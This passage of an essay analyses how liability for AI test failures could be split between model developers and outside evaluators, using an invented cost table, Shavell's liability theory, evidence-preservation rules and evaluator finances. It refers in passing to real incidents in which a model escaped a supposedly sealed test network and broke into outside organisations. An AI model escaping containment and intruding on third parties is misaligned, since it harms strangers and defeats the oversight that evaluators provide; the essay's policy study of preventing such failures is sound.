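METR caught a miscounted answer and weak reasoning, and its closer access should help it catch false statements of fact. A court could sensibly hold a developer or an evaluator accountable for these errors. But a careful judgement that turns out to be wrong is a poor basis for a legal claim while experts who have seen the same evidence still disagree.

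### Who can prevent the failure

Each company controls some precautions that the other doesn't. Irregular could have rechecked its invented company name, and Anthropic could have trained Mythos 5 to accept failure. Either could have tested the network for a route to the internet. Other precautions need both companies, such as the written description of each test's setup and assumptions that Irregular plans to agree on with its customers.

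An invented example shows how the law could encourage both a developer and its evaluator to be careful. The developer, Alder, hires the evaluator, Birch, to test a model's hacking skills. If the model escapes, it will do $100 million of damage to strangers. Alder can check the test setup at a cost of $0.3 million, and Birch can do its own check at a cost of $0.1 million. The expected harm is the chance of an escape multiplied by $100 million.

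| Who checks | Chance of escape | Expected harm | Cost of checks | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | $2.0m | $0 | $2.0m |
| Alder only | 0.5% | $0.5m | $0.3m | $0.8m |
| Birch only | 0.8% | $0.8m | $0.1m | $0.9m |
| Both | 0.1% | $0.1m | $0.4m | $0.5m |

The total is lowest, at $0.5 million, when both check. But each company considers only the part of the loss it would have to pay. Suppose the victims collect from Alder, and Birch must reimburse Alder for every loss up to C million dollars, whether or not Birch was careless. Alder then bears the remaining 100 − C million dollars.

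If Alder is already checking, Birch's check reduces the chance of an escape from 0.5% to 0.1%, or by 0.4 percentage points. This saves Birch 0.004 × C on average. The check costs $0.1 million, so it is worthwhile for Birch only if C is at least $0.1 million ÷ 0.004, which is $25 million.

If Birch is already checking, Alder's check reduces the chance by 0.7 percentage points, from 0.8% to 0.1%. This saves Alder an average of 0.007 × (100 − C) million dollars, and the check costs $0.3 million. The check is worth its cost to Alder only if Alder bears at least 0.3 ÷ 0.007, or about $42.9 million, so C can be no more than about $57.1 million.

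Both companies have a reason to check when the cap is between $25 million and about $57 million. With a cap of $40 million, for instance, Birch spends $100,000 to save an average of $160,000, and Alder spends $300,000 to save $420,000. In this range, each would also check if it expected the other not to, since its check would then prevent more harm.

A cap of zero makes Alder pay for everything with no recourse. Only Alder checks, and the total is $0.8 million. If Birch must reimburse the full $100 million, only Birch checks, and the total is $0.9 million. If the law protected both companies from every claim, neither would have a financial reason to check, and the total would be $2 million.

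In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell analysed joint precaution, where both the injurer and the victim can take care to avoid an accident. If the injurer must always pay in full, the victim has no financial reason to be careful. Shavell showed that the law can give both a reason by making payment depend on fault.

The same approach would work for Alder and Birch. Suppose a company pays the whole loss if it alone skips its check, and Alder pays if both check. Alder would expect to pay $0.8 million if it skipped, but $0.4 million for its check and the escapes that still happen. Birch would expect to pay $0.5 million if it skipped, but $0.1 million for its check. Both would therefore check, and nobody would need to calculate a cap.

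A safe harbour could be just as effective if it protected Alder only when Alder had made its own check, and if Birch still paid for skipping its own. The main difference would be in the remaining 0.1% of cases, when both companies have been careful and the model escapes anyway. Alder would pay for the loss under strict liability, but the victims would bear it under the safe harbour. A well-designed safe harbour might therefore preserve the companies' incentives to be careful and still treat victims badly.

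### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the two checks catch different problems. Alder's check prevents three-quarters of escapes and Birch's prevents 60%. If they worked independently, one in ten of the original escapes would get past both, so the chance of an escape would be 0.2% rather than 0.1%. The cap would then have to be between about $33 million and $50 million. If the companies mostly looked at the same things, and the chance with both checks stayed above 0.4%, it would be cheaper for Alder to check alone.

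Real losses also vary in size. With a $40 million cap, Birch would pay all of a $1 million loss, so Alder would have no reason to prevent losses of that size. No publicly known incident in Irregular's environment appears to have caused close to $40 million in damage. Sharing every loss in fixed proportions would solve this problem. In the example, Birch's share would have to be between 25% and about 57%, so a token 5% would not be enough.

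Many victims never sue, and some who do will lose. If victims collect in only half of cases, each company expects to pay half as much. Birch then needs a cap of at least $50 million before it will check, but Alder needs a cap of no more than about $14 million, so no cap works for both. In this example, a workable cap exists only if victims collect in at least 68% of cases. Anthropic had to tell the organisations it reached that its models had broken in, so 68% is an optimistic assumption for an AI test.

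There may be no cap that gets both companies to check, even when victims always collect. If Birch's check cost $0.3 million instead of $0.1 million, it would still be best for both to check, at a total cost of $0.7 million. But Birch would check only if the cap were at least $75 million, and Alder would stop checking if it were above $57 million. A rule based on fault would still work, provided a court could find out who had checked.

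The companies have other reasons to be careful. For example, if a scandal would cost Birch $15 million in lost business, a $10 million cap would be enough to make it check. Alder could also inspect Birch's work or make Birch prove that it had checked before each test. But either company may skip a check because it wrongly assumes the other has done it. Anthropic and Irregular appear to have had roughly this kind of misunderstanding about internet access.

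Nobody has published figures like these for a real AI test, but companies could estimate some of them. They could plant harmless faults in a test network, such as an open route to a computer they own, and count how many the developer and the evaluator each find. If each found most of the faults the other missed, both should have a financial reason to check. If one found nearly all the faults at a low cost, it would make sense for that company to bear most of the liability.

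Planted faults would reveal less about checks during a test. Irregular says most security products protect an organisation from attackers, and few protect outsiders from an AI agent inside the organisation. Until better tools exist, neither company may be able to monitor a test well, however much it would have to pay.

### Who can prove fault

A rule based on fault depends on records held by different companies. A transcript shows what the model did and what it had been told. The evaluator's network settings show whether the model could reach the internet, and the contract and emails may show who was supposed to check them. If a classifier was supposed to stop the model, its logs should show the score and the threshold. The victim may have only its own server logs, which can show an intrusion without showing which company it came from.

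Even a company that holds the records may miss the evidence. Anthropic used AI agents for its first search to save time, and the search missed the fourth incident. A developer that reports finding nothing after such a search may be honest but wrong, and few victims could afford to repeat the search.

Records may also disappear. That fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. A company that routinely deleted transcripts after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence before the incident was found. Under US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), which ComplexDiscovery discusses, a court can act when a party loses electronic records that it had a duty to preserve. But that duty generally begins only when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and the most serious sanctions require intent to deprive the other side of the information. An innocent deletion could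 therefore leave the victim with neither the evidence nor a remedy. A law requiring developers and evaluators to keep test records for several years would prevent this, whichever of them is liable.

Confidentiality is easier to manage once a case reaches court. A US court can order a company to produce relevant documents despite a private confidentiality agreement, and it can limit who sees the trade secrets in them. But the victim first has to learn enough to bring a claim. The developers and their chief executives have publicly supported evaluators' freedom to publish, but Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could reveal. One source said that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk.

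METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic redacted something, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That right is valuable because a regulator or plaintiff who reads the table at least knows what evidence to ask for.

Companies also need to share evidence with each other soon after an incident. Irregular wants them to agree in advance on how to exchange model transcripts. Without such an agreement, lawyers may spend the first days negotiating access while a flaw remains open at another customer.

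Someone still has to decide what to infer when evidence is missing. Buck says that if an evaluator makes its best guess about a secretive developer, a developer with something to hide does better by staying silent, but if the evaluator assumes the worst, its ratings may lose credibility. AI Lab Watch, which rates developers' safety practices, gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed little about its security. Some people at Google DeepMind then considered the ratings less credible.

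A court can treat missing evidence more strictly than a rating project can, because the court is deciding who bears the consequences of the gap rather than estimating how secure a company is. The EU's new product liability rules already let courts presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose evidence. Legislators could apply similar reasoning to testing. Anthropic now expects outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. If the law also required a signed and dated record of each check, a missing record could count as evidence that nobody had checked. Keeping the record would take very little effort, and a victim could prove the omission without reading thousands of transcripts.

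This would make evaluator liability practical for simple matters such as sealed networks and missing logs. It would help much less with a claim that an evaluator had misjudged a model, because a court would have to decide what a reasonable expert would have concluded, perhaps from evidence that the developer had redacted from the published report.

### Who can pay

A victim who can prove that an evaluator was careless may still not collect if the evaluator has too little money. Irregular is one of the better-funded evaluators. ComplexDiscovery reports that it raised $80 million in September 2025, at a reported valuation of $450 million. The valuation is an estimate of what the company's shares are worth, not cash it holds, and it would probably fall after a disaster. Irregular may also have spent part of the $80 million.

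Even if Irregular still had all the money from its funding round, paying $25 million, the lowest workable cap in the example, would take 31% of it. Paying $57 million would take 71%. If one fault harmed strangers during tests for four developers, four claims of $25 million would exceed the whole round.

When developers share an evaluator, a lower cap can also be enough. Suppose a single $0.1 million check protects four developers' tests, each of which could otherwise cause $100 million of damage. Birch avoids four possible payments by checking once, so a cap of $6.25 million per developer gives it the same incentive as a cap of $25 million with one developer. If all four tests failed together, Birch would owe $25 million, which is a heavy cost for a company with $80 million but might not bankrupt it. The developers would have to pay the remaining $375 million.

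An evaluator with few assets can be careless even when it is liable for everything, as Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If Birch has only $10 million, it can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders. When Alder checks, Birch's own check saves Birch an average of $40,000, so Birch won't spend $100,000 on it. Raising the legal limit on Birch's liability from $10 million to $100 million wouldn't change that decision. Insurance could pay the victims, but it would improve Birch's conduct only if the insurer required the check or charged more without it.

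The problem is worse for nonprofits such as METR, which are valuable partly because they don't depend on developers for most of their income. A single large judgment could close such an organization. For the errors a nonprofit evaluator is likely to make, a duty to correct mistakes promptly would probably do more good than a large claim for damages.

Bigger evaluators are entering the market. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Neither company has set this money aside to compensate victims, but Accenture could pay for mistakes that would bankrupt Irregular. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may have a financial interest in a model passing.

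In its announcement about hiring Accenture, Anthropic wrote that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility." Developers can usually pay more than their evaluators. Anthropic has agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, nearly nineteen times what Irregular raised in 2025. If a victim must be able to collect a large sum, the developer is the more reliable source, and it can seek repayment from the evaluator afterwards.

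The evaluator's finances matter less when losses are small. A company that spent $50,000 investigating a break-in could probably recover the money from Irregular as easily as from Google, if it proved its case. Whether evaluators can pay for most of the harm they cause therefore depends on how often large losses happen, and the record of incidents is too short to show that.

Developers and evaluators could answer some of the other questions now by disclosing how much insurance an evaluator carries and where its contracts cap its liability. The contracts between Irregular and its customers are still private, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular stood to lose enough from a leak to make a careful check worth its cost.
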